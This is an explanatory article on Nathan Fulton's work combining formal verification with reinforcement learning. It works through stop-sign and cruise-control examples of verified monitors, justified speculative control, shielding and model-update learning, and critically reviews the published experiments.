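# Nathan Fulton on provably safe reinforcement learning through formal methods

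## What problem did Nathan Fulton set out to solve, and with what tools?

Nathan Fulton is a computer scientist whose research combines formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's profile *Nathan Fulton*, he studied computer science and mathematics at Carthage College and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, in André Platzer's Logical Systems Lab. There he was a core developer of KeYmaera X, a program for proving that computer-controlled machines move safely. He then worked as a research scientist at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, moved to Amazon Web Services, and later returned to IBM Research, whose page *Nathan Fulton* lists his field as AI models for code and structured data.

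The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, provided part of the money for the safety work. It recommended $200,000 for Platzer's project "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls physical motion, such as a car, a train or an aircraft. Researchers had already used Platzer's earlier prover, KeYmaera, to analyse ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, but the analysis took a great deal of labour, which the project aimed to reduce. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, lists a paper by Fulton, several talks and major contributions to KeYmaera X among the early results. Two years later, in *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer credited the same grant and money from DARPA, the research agency of the US military.

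### The gap between proof and learning

A safety proof about a car is a proof about a model of the car. An engineer writes equations for the car's motion and rules for its controller, then proves that no run of the two together ends in a collision. If the real brakes are weaker than the equations assume, the car may crash even though the proof is correct. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) note in *ModelPlex* that any model deviates from the real world. Adding detail does not easily solve this, because detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often intractable to verify, as Fulton and Platzer (2018) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*.

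In reinforcement learning, the learner is in some state (for a car, a position and a speed), picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. As Platzer (2019) describes in *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, the algorithm tries actions, observes how the whole sequence turned out, and raises the probability of actions that have tended to end well. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The algorithm can learn from a simulator or the machine itself, without equations of motion, so learned controllers can cope with situations that nobody wrote down in advance.

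But the procedure doesn't rule out bad actions. The finished policy has no safety guarantee, and the learner may find out that running a stop sign is bad only by running one, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a street. More practice can't fully make up for the lack of a guarantee, because position and speed vary continuously and, as Platzer notes, even an endless series of experiments would not try every action in every state.

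Fulton cites Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, to explain why driving a learned controller and counting accidents is not a practical way to show that it is safe. They calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. To see where the low end of that range comes from, suppose a fleet causes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers in the United States at the time. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is then roughly e^(−1.09n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet therefore needs 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it does no worse than that rate. The trade-press article *The Problem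 with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same RAND figure.

In a December 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a correspondent discusses another of RAND's figures, 8.8 billion miles, which would take 100 cars about 400 years of driving day and night. The correspondent objects that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would finish in 14 years. The objection to the arithmetic is fair, but those cars would be driving among other people before anyone had shown them to be safe.

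Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) also argue in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that, under a purely statistical approach, even a slight modification to a system means certifying it all over again. A bigger fleet does not solve this problem. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the fatal Uber crash in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a modified system is as safe as the original. A controller that keeps learning changes with every update, so its statistical certification would never be complete.

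### The car at the stop sign

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, including those that no test driver happens to meet. To see what such a proof looks like, take the example that Fulton and colleagues use, a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position *x* with speed *v* and acceleration *a*, and the sign is at position *m*. The car can accelerate at *A* or brake at *b*, and its controller makes a new decision at least every *ε* seconds. The claim that the car never passes the sign is a single formula:

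```
v² ≤ 2b(m−x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →
[{ { a := −b  ∪  ?(2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv)); a := A };
   t := 0;
   { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
}*]  x ≤ m
```

Its general shape is init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe, where *ctrl* is the controller and *plant* is the engineering term for the physical process it controls. The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and ∧ means "and". The part inside the square brackets is a hybrid program, which combines discrete control choices with differential equations for physical motion. The brackets mean "after every possible run of this program". The semicolon means "and then", and the star means "repeat the part in parentheses any number of times, including zero".

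Inside the controller, := sets a variable, and ∪ is a free choice between the programs on either side of it. The question mark is a test: a run continues only if the condition after it is true. So the car may always brake, but it may accelerate only when the long inequality holds. The plant then resets a clock *t* and lets time pass. Position changes at the rate *v* (that is what x′ = v means), and speed changes at the rate *a*. The conditions after the & sign keep the clock from passing *ε* before the controller runs again, and keep the speed from falling below zero, since braking does not make a car reverse.

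One writes and proves such formulas in differential dynamic logic. Its brackets deliberately cover every run, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that a disturbance with a probability of 5% may still occur at some point in a long drive, so it is not safe to leave it out.

Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, with *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *ε* = 1 s. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 100 + 7 × 22 = 254 and the left-hand side is 10(m−x), so the car may accelerate only if the sign is at least 25.4 m away. During one second of acceleration it covers 11 m and reaches 12 m/s. It then needs another 14.4 m to stop, and 11 + 14.4 = 25.4. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive the test for a nearly identical car in the same way, by adding the distance covered while accelerating to the distance needed to stop afterwards.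 A controller that checked only its current stopping distance, 10 m, might accelerate when the sign was 20 m away. A second later the car would be 9 m from the sign at 12 m/s, and could not stop in time even with the hardest braking the model allows.

### Why the proof works

The loop can repeat any number of times, so nobody can check its rounds one by one. A loop invariant makes it possible to prove safety for any number of rounds. It is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and stays true after every round of control and motion. For this car the invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m−x), which means the car can still stop in the distance it has left.

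It holds at the start because the formula assumes it. It implies safety because v² is never negative and *b* is positive, so m−x cannot be negative either, and x ≤ m. The remaining fact takes some algebra. Suppose the car brakes for *t* seconds. Its speed becomes v − bt and its position x + vt − bt²/2. Put these into the invariant, and both sides change by exactly the same amount, −2bvt + b²t², so the inequality survives. Suppose instead that the car accelerates for the full *ε* seconds. The invariant then requires

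(v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − vε − Aε²/2),

and multiplying this out gives the test in the program, term for term. If the controller gets its next turn sooner, the car is slower and further back than this, and the inequality holds with room to spare.

So the condition on accelerating comes from the proof, and an engineer who forgot it would soon find out. Quesel and colleagues tried a version of their car with no test on acceleration. KeYmaera returned a counterexample in which a car 23 units short of the sign, with a speed of 986 and an acceleration of 38, is 75.79 units past it after a tenth of a time unit. The speed is absurd, but the model allowed it. Platzer considers the requirements discovered this way the most valuable result of the exercise, apart from the proof itself.

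KeYmaera X carries out such arguments mechanically. It splits a choice between braking and accelerating into two separate proofs, replaces simple differential equations with their solutions, and ends up with statements of real-number arithmetic that a decision procedure can settle. Trust in the result depends on a small core of code, which Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, put at about 1,652 lines, compared with 65,989 for the older KeYmaera. The code that searches for proofs is outside that core, so a mistake in it can waste time but cannot make a false formula a theorem.

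The tool still has limits, because no algorithm can prove every true formula of this kind. The computation needed for the arithmetic can also grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which is a strong reason to keep models simple. In *KeYmaera X*, a lecture that opens with the stop-sign model, Fulton (2017) told his audience that "you need to provide the model and sometimes help the proof".

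### From the proof to checks on the road

So far, the proof applies only to a model, not to a real car. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, turns the verified formula into conditions in ordinary arithmetic that a car's computer can evaluate as the car drives, and proves that they match the model. The conditions may be stricter than necessary and raise false alarms, but when they are true, Fulton and Platzer can state that the execution is safe.

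A controller monitor checks a proposed action before the car carries it out. For the stop-sign car its essential line is:

```
a_new = −b   or   ( a_new = A  and  2b(m−x) ≥ v² + (A+b)(Aε² + 2εv) )
```

A model monitor checks afterwards whether the car moved as the equations predict:

```
0 ≤ t ≤ ε   and   v_new = v + at ≥ 0   and   x_new = x + vt + at²/2
```

The complete versions also check that quantities such as the position of the sign have stayed fixed, and the complete model monitor checks that the model allowed the action. If the car brakes for one second from 10 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 5 m/s and 7.5 m of travel. If the sensors instead report 7 m/s, perhaps because the road is icy, the model monitor returns false, even though braking correctly passed the controller monitor. In the 2016 tutorial, when a check fails, the system vetoes the controller's choice and carries out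 a known safe action. This fallback is less reliable on ice, because the proof that braking is safe assumed brakes that work at full strength.

Even when the model fits perfectly, verification does not determine which safe action a controller should take. The controller monitor always accepts braking, so a car that brakes at every opportunity is provably safe, but if it starts far enough back it never reaches the sign. At 10 m/s and 60 m from the sign, the model permits both braking and accelerating and does not specify which is better. Platzer recommends leaving such choices open because a single proof then covers every controller that stays within them. Fulton and Platzer observe that verification proves a set of actions safe but does not identify the most efficient one, which takes significant extra effort to find. Reinforcement learning uses experience to pick good actions, and justified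 speculative control, their 2018 method, lets the learner experiment among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.

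## How does justified speculative control keep a learning system safe?

Justified speculative control places ModelPlex's two monitors between the learner and the car, and leaves the learner itself unchanged. Fulton and Platzer write the procedure for any reinforcement learning algorithm that supplies two functions: *choose*, which picks an action from a set, and *update*, which revises what the algorithm has learned. In outline it runs like this:

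```
previous := start;  current := start;  last := "do nothing"
repeat until the task is over:
    if the model monitor accepts (previous, last, current):
        action := choose(actions the controller monitor accepts in current)
    else:
        action := choose(all actions)
    previous := current
    current  := the state that results from the action
    last     := action
    update(previous, action, current)
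```

On the first round nothing has moved yet, so the model monitor passes automatically. On every later round, if the last motion fits the verified equations, *choose* receives only the actions that the controller monitor accepts in the current state. If it doesn't fit, the proof no longer covers this car, and *choose* receives every action, proved or not. The car then carries out the chosen action, and the learner updates itself on the result. (The published listing omits the line that records the last action, but the formal definition behind the safety theorem includes it.)

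Take the stop-sign car again, with *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *ε* = 1 s, and suppose the learner earns more reward the closer to the sign it stops. It starts 30 m away at 10 m/s. One possible run looks like this:

| Distance to sign | Speed | 2b(m−x) | Needed to accelerate | Actions offered | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 300 | 254 | both | accelerate |
| 19 m | 12 m/s | 190 | 326 | brake | brake |
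| 9.5 m | 7 m/s | 95 | 161 | brake | brake |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 50 | 46 | both | accelerate |
| 2 m | 4 m/s | 20 | 86 | brake | brake |

The car stops 0.4 m short of the sign. If it had braked in the fourth row instead, it would have stopped 4.6 m short, which is just as safe but earns less reward. The learner can discover this difference by trying both.

If the car instead starts 25 m from the sign at the same speed, the left-hand side is 250, just under the 254 required, so *choose* receives braking as its only option.

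### Why every step is safe

In their Theorem 1, Fulton and Platzer prove that a learner run this way stays safe at every step, provided that two things are true. There must be a valid proof of init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe, with the car starting in a state that satisfies *init*. And the environment must fit the model throughout, which they define as follows. Write u(s) for the state just after the controller has set action *u* in state *s*, before anything has moved, and E(s, u) for the state that the real environment then produces. For all states and actions:

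```
if    ctrl  allows the step from s to u(s),
then  plant allows the step from u(s) to E(s, u).
```

The algorithm as listed also assumes that the controller monitor always accepts at least one action. The theorem holds without this assumption because, in the formal version, the learning process simply ends when no action is left. The assumption matters in practice because a real car would keep rolling. The stop-sign car satisfies it because its monitor always accepts braking. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that from every safe state there is some sequence of safe actions.

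The proof is an induction on the loop invariant, which for this car is v² ≤ 2b(m−x) and holds at the start. Suppose it holds after some number of rounds. The environment fits the model, so the model monitor passes, and the learner can pick only an action that the controller monitor accepts. That monitor accepts only steps that *ctrl* allows, and by the second premise, the motion that follows is a step that *plant* allows. The original proof established that *ctrl* followed by *plant* preserves the invariant, so the invariant also holds after the next round. The invariant implies that the car has not passed the sign. In the run above, v² is 100, 144, 49, 4 and 16, and never exceeds the value in the third column.

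ModelPlex's monitors may raise false alarms. A false alarm from the controller monitor only keeps the learner from taking a safe action, but one from the model monitor makes every action available, including the unsafe ones. The safety guarantee therefore needs a model monitor that passes whenever the model is right, and Fulton and Platzer restrict the guarantee to environments in which that monitor never returns false.

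The induction does not depend on how *choose* picks an action or what *update* does with the result, so the theorem covers a learner that uses a table of numbers, one that uses a deep neural network and one that picks at random. It also covers training, because the induction runs over the learner's steps from the first one. Fulton and Platzer contrast this with methods that analyse a policy after training, which are suitable only if nothing can go wrong during training.

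Extracting the finished policy and running it without the monitor also requires a fallback policy already known to be safe, probably because a learner never visits every state. In states it has not visited, its policy may choose an arbitrary action, and the monitor is no longer there to reject it. For the stop-sign car, the fallback could be to brake. In their review of the same year, Fulton and Platzer say that the theorem makes extracted policies safe, but they do not repeat this condition.

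### No crashes, but a car that falls behind

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must not hit it. The state is the gap between the cars and how fast that gap is changing. The follower can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed.

The learner used Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state and action. After each step it moves the entry towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Here *r* is the reward received, *γ* discounts future reward, and the maximum is the highest entry for the new state *s′*. The finished policy takes the action with the highest entry for the current state. A table needs a finite number of states, so the experimenters divided the gap and its rate of change into discrete steps.

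They trained one learner with the monitors and one without, for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They then ran each resulting policy from every initial state, leaving out those from which even the hardest braking would end in a crash. That left 12,848 states, with these outcomes:

| Training steps | Method | Crash | Fall behind | Steady following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
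| 1,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | Justified speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, so they mainly confirm that the program implements the method correctly. Ordinary Q-learning is a weak baseline, since it crashed from about 82% of the states and hardly improved with a hundred times more training.

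The monitors mostly turned crashes into cases where the car "fell behind", meaning that it braked too often and lost the lead car. In Fulton and Platzer's table, the guarded learner falls behind in over 12,000 states at every budget, against about 2,200 for the ordinary learner, although their text says it falls behind in significantly fewer. The guarded learner follows steadily three to seven times as often, but mostly because it crashes less. Among the states where a policy avoided a crash, the guarded learner followed steadily in 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.7% at the three budgets, and the ordinary learner in 1.9%, 4.0% and 3.1%. These are different sets of states, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the monitors taught the learner to follow better.

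Fulton and Platzer point out that a controller that always widened the gap would satisfy their model. It would also have zero crashes, without learning anything. The experiment therefore supports the safety claim much better than the abstract's claim that the method retains the performance benefits of reinforcement learning. They call the results preliminary and leave richer environments and stronger learning algorithms to future work.

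### Was it the first?

The 2018 paper describes justified speculative control as "the first approach toward provably safe Reinforcement Learning". Taken literally, this claim is hard to defend, because Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) presented a method with much the same aim at the same conference and had posted it online the previous August. Like justified speculative control, the shield in their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, keeps a learner safe during both training and use and works with many learning algorithms.

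A shield starts from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The rule is written in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the system plays against the environment. Working backwards from the unsafe states, it marks every state from which the environment can force the system into one. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the algorithm also marks the states where the car is just before the edge at high speed. The unmarked states form the "winning region". From each state in this region, the system has an action that keeps it there whatever the environment does, so the region plays the same role as a loop invariant. The shield can then give the learner a list of safe actions,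 as justified speculative control does, or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe.

Fulton and Platzer's method differs in covering continuous physics directly, without a finite model, but that alone does not make it the first such method. Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, had already wrapped a learner inside a controller based on reachability analysis, which calculates the states that a moving system can get into. The outer controller guarded against worst-case disturbances, which the method estimated as it ran so that the protection was neither too strict nor too loose. They used it on a real quadrotor helicopter to learn an altitude controller that outperformed the one they had tuned by hand, whereas Fulton and Platzer tested their method only in simulation.

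Their paper cites neither of these works. It argues that its method is new because earlier methods took their knowledge of safe actions from more ad hoc sources, whereas this one has a chain of evidence from a verified model through the monitors to the learner. It also distinguishes between optimising among proved actions and speculating once the model has failed. Only the model's safety proof and the monitors' correctness are computer-checked in this chain. Theorem 1 has an ordinary mathematical proof, in a technical report.

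Fulton and Platzer's method was an early, and perhaps the first, way to apply a theorem prover's result about continuous motion to a reinforcement learner. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues credit the pair with independently introducing ideas related to shielding, in continuous settings and with a theorem prover. Two of these researchers helped invent shielding for learners. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Fulton co-wrote, lists his earlier method and shielding in the same family of methods.

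### Proving the network itself safe

In a 2019 project, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built on ModelPlex, which justified speculative control also uses, to design a verified fallback controller that takes over from the main one whenever a collision is imminent. The group did not test justified speculative control itself. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team came to see that the two controllers may interfere with each other, so that the vehicle makes no progress towards its goal. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens. Justified speculative control is less exposed to this problem because the learner chooses only from safe actions and can adapt to them. The cruise-control results show that the method can still be safe but not very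 useful.

In response, the laboratory tried to verify the neural network directly, so that no second controller would have to intervene. It named this project Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), which is unrelated to Fulton's later method with the same initials. The laboratory found the problem too difficult in general and worked with small networks.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, took this route much further, and they did it with the same ingredients as the 2018 method. They begin with a verified model, its loop invariant and its controller monitor. But instead of evaluating the monitor on each action as the car drives, they ask once, before deployment, whether

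```
invariant(state)  →  controller_monitor(state, network's action)
```

is true for every state. If it is, the network never proposes an action that the monitor would reject, so the monitor has nothing to do and the original safety proof applies to the network for unlimited time. To answer the question, they search for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action fails the monitor.

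They applied this to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. They considered intruding aircraft in level flight and checked eight cases that differ in the last advice the pilot received. The networks were safe in two cases and unsafe in six, each of which had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the advice, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. In a separate test on steering an airship in wind, a controller with very good average performance was unsafe in large parts of its range.

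Direct verification finds faults that a runtime guard would only cover up, and engineers can use the counterexamples to retrain the network. Its main drawback is that it doesn't scale to large networks. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 artificial neurons, which they considered close to the limit for proofs about a network's whole range of inputs. A controller monitor doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it takes the same amount of computation for 270 neurons as for 270 million. Direct verification also applies only to a finished network, so it gives no protection during learning. Both methods depend on the same model of the physics.

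### Guarding a learner in 2025 and 2026

Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can now handle models with billions of states, though real applications may require far more. Researchers first tried shields in computer games and have only recently begun using them in robots and autonomous driving. A shield often speeds up learning by keeping the learner from spending time on disastrous actions, but it can also slow learning, since the learner may be able to learn something about its task from unsafe states.

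In one of their experiments, a simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings while the wind occasionally pushed it off course. One shield allowed no risk of a crash within the next 20 steps, and two others allowed a risk of 3% and 5%. With the strictest shield, the drone took a long detour around a building. With either of the looser ones, it flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward, but it sometimes crashed in training. Fulton and Platzer are on the strict side of this trade-off between safety and performance because they insist on covering every possible disturbance.

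A guard can also be too strict because its designer doesn't know the machine well enough. Suppose the engineer of the stop-sign car can only be sure that the brakes deliver 3 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s would then need 35 m to accelerate and stop, 11 m for the acceleration and 24 m for the braking. The guard would forbid accelerating 30 m from the sign, even though the car's actual brakes, at 5 m/s², make it safe. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), including Platzer, prove safety once for a model with unknown quantities and let the controller monitor use bounds on those quantities. As measurements come in, a statistical procedure tightens the bounds and the monitor permits more actions. The guarantee becomes probabilistic, because noisy measurements can produce wrong bounds.

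Finding the invariant is also hard, and it gets harder as the number of variables grows. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid writing one down by using a backup policy. They count a state as safe if a simulation shows that the backup would bring the system into a small, certified region in time, without breaking a safety rule on the way. For the stop-sign car, the backup would be braking and the certified region would be standing still, which gives the same condition as before, v² ≤ 2b(m−x). For a more complicated machine, they train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. A second learner then learns the task, and a final layer replaces each action the learner proposes with the nearest one that keeps the backup available.

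They tested this on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to fly a loop with a flip under a 3 m ceiling, although the target path rose to 3.5 m. The quadrotor never broke the ceiling in 10,000 test flights. Its typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.99 m for an earlier shielding method that was also perfectly safe. Training took about 13.5 hours on a single graphics processor, and each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

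A comparison by Yun and colleagues supports Fulton and Platzer's decision to use the guard during learning. When Yun and colleagues added the final layer only after training, the quadrotor remained perfectly safe but followed the loop 41–45% less accurately. Evidently, a learner that practises within its limits learns to use them better. The guarantee requires a known model of the motion with no randomness, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real aircraft.

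## What happens when the model of the world is wrong?

Suppose rain has reduced the stop-sign car's braking from the 5 m/s² in the verified model to 3 m/s². The car is 26 m from the sign and travelling at 10 m/s. The left-hand side of the guard's inequality is 260 and the right-hand side is 254, so the guard permits acceleration. One second later the car has covered 11 m and reached 12 m/s. It now needs 24 m to stop on the wet road but has only 15 m left.

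The model monitor still passes, because the rain affects only the brakes and the car has accelerated as the equations predict. The error shows up after a second of braking, when the speed should be 7 m/s but the sensors measure 9 m/s. By then the sign is 4.5 m away and the car needs 13.5 m to stop, so neither braking nor accelerating will keep it from passing the sign.

The 2018 theorem assumes that the environment fits the model in every state and for every action. That stopped being true when the road got wet, so the car had no guarantee even while both monitors were passing. The guarantee does not return if the model becomes accurate again. If the road is dry from this point on and the learner brakes at the full 5 m/s², the car still needs 8.1 m to stop and has only 4.5 m. The original proof shows that verified actions preserve the invariant v² ≤ 2b(m−x), but here the invariant is already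 false, because v² is 81 and the right-hand side is 45. Fulton and Platzer concede in a footnote to their 2018 review that the safety guarantee is lost unless there is a bound on how far reality departs from the model.

### Acting without a proof

Once the model monitor returns false, justified speculative control lets the learner choose any action. Fulton and Platzer call this speculation "justified" because the bans on actions came from the model's equations, which observation has just shown to be wrong. An action that the model rules out might be the one that avoids a crash.

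This is a reason to distrust the ban, but not to think the banned actions are any good. A model that overestimates the brakes still correctly predicts that braking slows the car. On the wet road, lifting the ban adds only the option to accelerate, which would make matters worse.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that guides the learner while it is speculating, when it has no proof to rely on. They turned the model monitor's true-or-false output into a distance between the model's prediction and the sensor readings. The learner earns more reward the smaller this distance is, which should lead it back to states that the model describes. Taken literally, this reward would favor accelerating over braking on the wet road, because braking produces an error of 2 m/s every second and accelerating produces none.

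Their experiment tested milder errors. It used the same cruise-control simulation as before, but with a probability of 5% the simulation moved the cars two units closer together than the model predicted. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training steps, the policy learned with the basic method crashed from 3, 7 and 5 of the 12,848 starting states, while ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,950, 10,546 and 10,561. The basic method therefore tolerates small, occasional errors. But the comparison with Q-learning is weak evidence about the effect of model error, because Q-learning had crashed almost as often without any.

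Fulton and Platzer then compared the basic method with the variant at perturbation levels of 5%, 25% and 50%. The basic method crashed from 3, 18 and 41 states, and the variant from 2, 16 and 34. They conclude that the variant begins to do better as the perturbation grows, but they report no repeated runs. At the 5% level, the basic method's count had ranged from 3 to 7 when only the length of training changed, so the first two differences, of one and two states, could easily be chance. The third, of seven states, is weak evidence.

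Fulton and his colleagues later wrote, in the 2019 workshop paper *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, that rewarding a small prediction error seems to work when errors are small and intermittent, but is "not a particularly principled approach". They would rather have the system work out why its prediction failed, build a model that corrects the mistake, and derive a new controller with a new proof.

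### Keeping several models at once

A method along these lines already existed. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start from the admission that an engineer may not know which model is right. Their method, model update learning, begins with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof and its own pair of monitors. In outline:

```
M := the set of verified models
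repeat until the task is over:
    if the car has already acted:
        M := the models in M whose model monitor accepts the last motion
    action := choose(actions that every model in M accepts in the current state)
    carry out the action, observe the result, update the learner
```

The stop-sign car could have two models that differ only in how quickly it slows when braking, with 5 m/s² for a dry road and 3 m/s² for a wet one. At 10 m/s, the dry-road model permits acceleration if the car is at least 25.4 m from the sign, while the wet-road model requires at least 35 m. The car may accelerate only when both models permit it, so it must be at least 35 m away.

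The car is again on the wet road, 26 m from the sign. Acceleration is not allowed under the wet-road model, so the car brakes. After one second it is travelling at 7 m/s, where the dry-road model predicted 5 m/s, and the algorithm discards the dry-road model. The car has 17.5 m left and needs about 8.2 m to stop, so it stops well before the sign. If the road had been dry, the same second of braking would have ruled out the wet-road model instead. From then on, the car would have been allowed to accelerate when travelling at 10 m/s as long as it was at least 25.4 m from the sign.

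The safety theorem guarantees that the system is safe at every step if the initial set contains a model that is accurate in the sense of the 2018 theorem, even if the learner doesn't know which model that is. This holds because an accurate model's monitor never rejects what happens, so the algorithm never discards that model. Every action the learner takes must therefore pass the accurate model's controller monitor, and the 2018 argument applies to that model.

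The definition also requires that in every state at least one action is acceptable under all the remaining models. Braking always meets this requirement for the stop-sign car. A car that had to swerve left under one model and right under another would have no acceptable action.

The algorithm needs one of its models to be accurate, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose the brakes actually deliver 4 m/s². One second of braking takes the car from 10 to 6 m/s, which matches neither model, so the algorithm discards both, even though assuming the weaker brakes would have been safe. A noisy speed sensor could also make it discard a correct model if that model's monitor left no margin for error. The accurate model must also stay accurate. If the car brakes on a dry stretch, discards the wet-road model and then meets a puddle, the only model it has left is wrong.

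When no models are left, any action meets the condition "every model in M accepts the action", because no model rules it out. The algorithm therefore permits every action, as justified speculative control does after a violation. In their 2018 review, Fulton and Platzer suggest that the system could then look for an unverified model that gives reasonable behaviour, but only as a last resort.

### Choosing actions that test the models

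The two brake models make the same prediction about acceleration, so a learner that kept accelerating would never find out how good its brakes were. Fulton and Platzer add an active version of the algorithm, which compares the models' predictions and sometimes requires an action that would rule a model out. Reinforcement learning already has to balance trying new actions against using the ones that have worked. The active version adds a third aim, eliminating models, but still considers only actions that are safe under every model in the set.

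They prove that this process converges to the accurate model under a strong condition. In every state, each wrong model must have some action that is safe under all the models and that distinguishes it from the accurate one. If this holds and the learner keeps experimenting with some fixed probability, the chance that any wrong model remains in the set tends to zero.

Without that condition, even a learner that picks a useful experiment whenever one exists can get stuck. Fulton and Platzer's counterexample has one variable, *x*, and three candidate equations for how it changes: x′ = 0, x′ = 5 and x′ = x. The controller can set *x* to 1 only at time zero, and it can also set *x* to 0. Suppose it chooses 0 and *x* stays there. This experiment is useful because it rules out x′ = 5, but both remaining equations keep *x* at 0. The controller could tell them apart only by setting *x* to 1, which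 it can no longer do.

Failure to converge doesn't make the system unsafe, because the learner still obeys the limits set by every model it hasn't ruled out. Together, those limits are stricter than it needs.

### Changing a model together with its proof

The method needs a supply of verified models, and proving each one safe from scratch would be laborious. Fulton and Platzer instead generate them with verification-preserving model updates. Each update takes a model and the script that proves it safe, and returns a changed model with its own safety proof script.

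A model's differential equations are an assumption about the world, and its controller's conditions follow from those equations and the safety requirement. An update can therefore change the equations to correct a suspected error or fit new data, then derive a matching controller and proof. This takes a lot of computation, so it is easiest to do at design time.

One of the five updates in their library adds a disturbance to the equations. For the stop-sign car, v′ = a becomes v′ = a + d, where *d* is unknown but lies within fixed bounds. If *d* can be anything from 0 to 2 m/s², braking at 5 m/s² may slow the car by as little as 3 m/s², and accelerating at 2 m/s² may speed it up by as much as 4 m/s². The updated controller has to allow for both. At 10 m/s, the car might cover 12 m in the next second and reach 14 m/s, then need another 32.7 m to stop, so it may accelerate only if the stop sign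 is at least 44.7 m away. The proof's invariant becomes v² ≤ 2(b − 2)(m−x). This model covers brakes of 4 m/s², which the pair of exact models did not, but it is stricter than either.

Another update turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. It adds equations for the obstacle's motion around a circle and rewrites the controller so the robot avoids the whole circle instead of a single point. It also adds steps to the proof showing that the obstacle never leaves the circle. A robot with both the original and the updated model in its set can stay safe while it determines whether the obstacle ahead moves.

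The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It takes a safety requirement and data from earlier runs, and produces equations, a controller and a proof, but it works only for a limited class of mostly simple, linear systems.

A designer can also apply updates to models that earlier updates produced. As Fulton and Platzer point out, this weakens the theorem's premise, because nobody has to write down the accurate model as long as some chain of updates leads to it from a model that somebody did write down. But people still have to foresee the kinds of error that the updates describe, and every model added to the set may forbid more actions until experience rules that model out.

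### How it compared with the 2018 method

Fulton and Platzer returned to cruise control for their main test, this time multiplying the car's acceleration by an unknown factor. The factor stayed the same throughout an episode but could change between episodes, so the error was persistent, like the effect of a wet road. Over 1,000 training episodes of at most 100 steps each, model update learning never crashed, while the older method, justified speculative control, crashed 204 times. The new method also collected substantially more reward.

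The 204 crashes show how little protection the 2018 method gives when the model is wrong for a whole episode. The result of zero crashes is less informative because the experimenters made sure the set of models contained the true one, in which case the theorem predicts no crashes.

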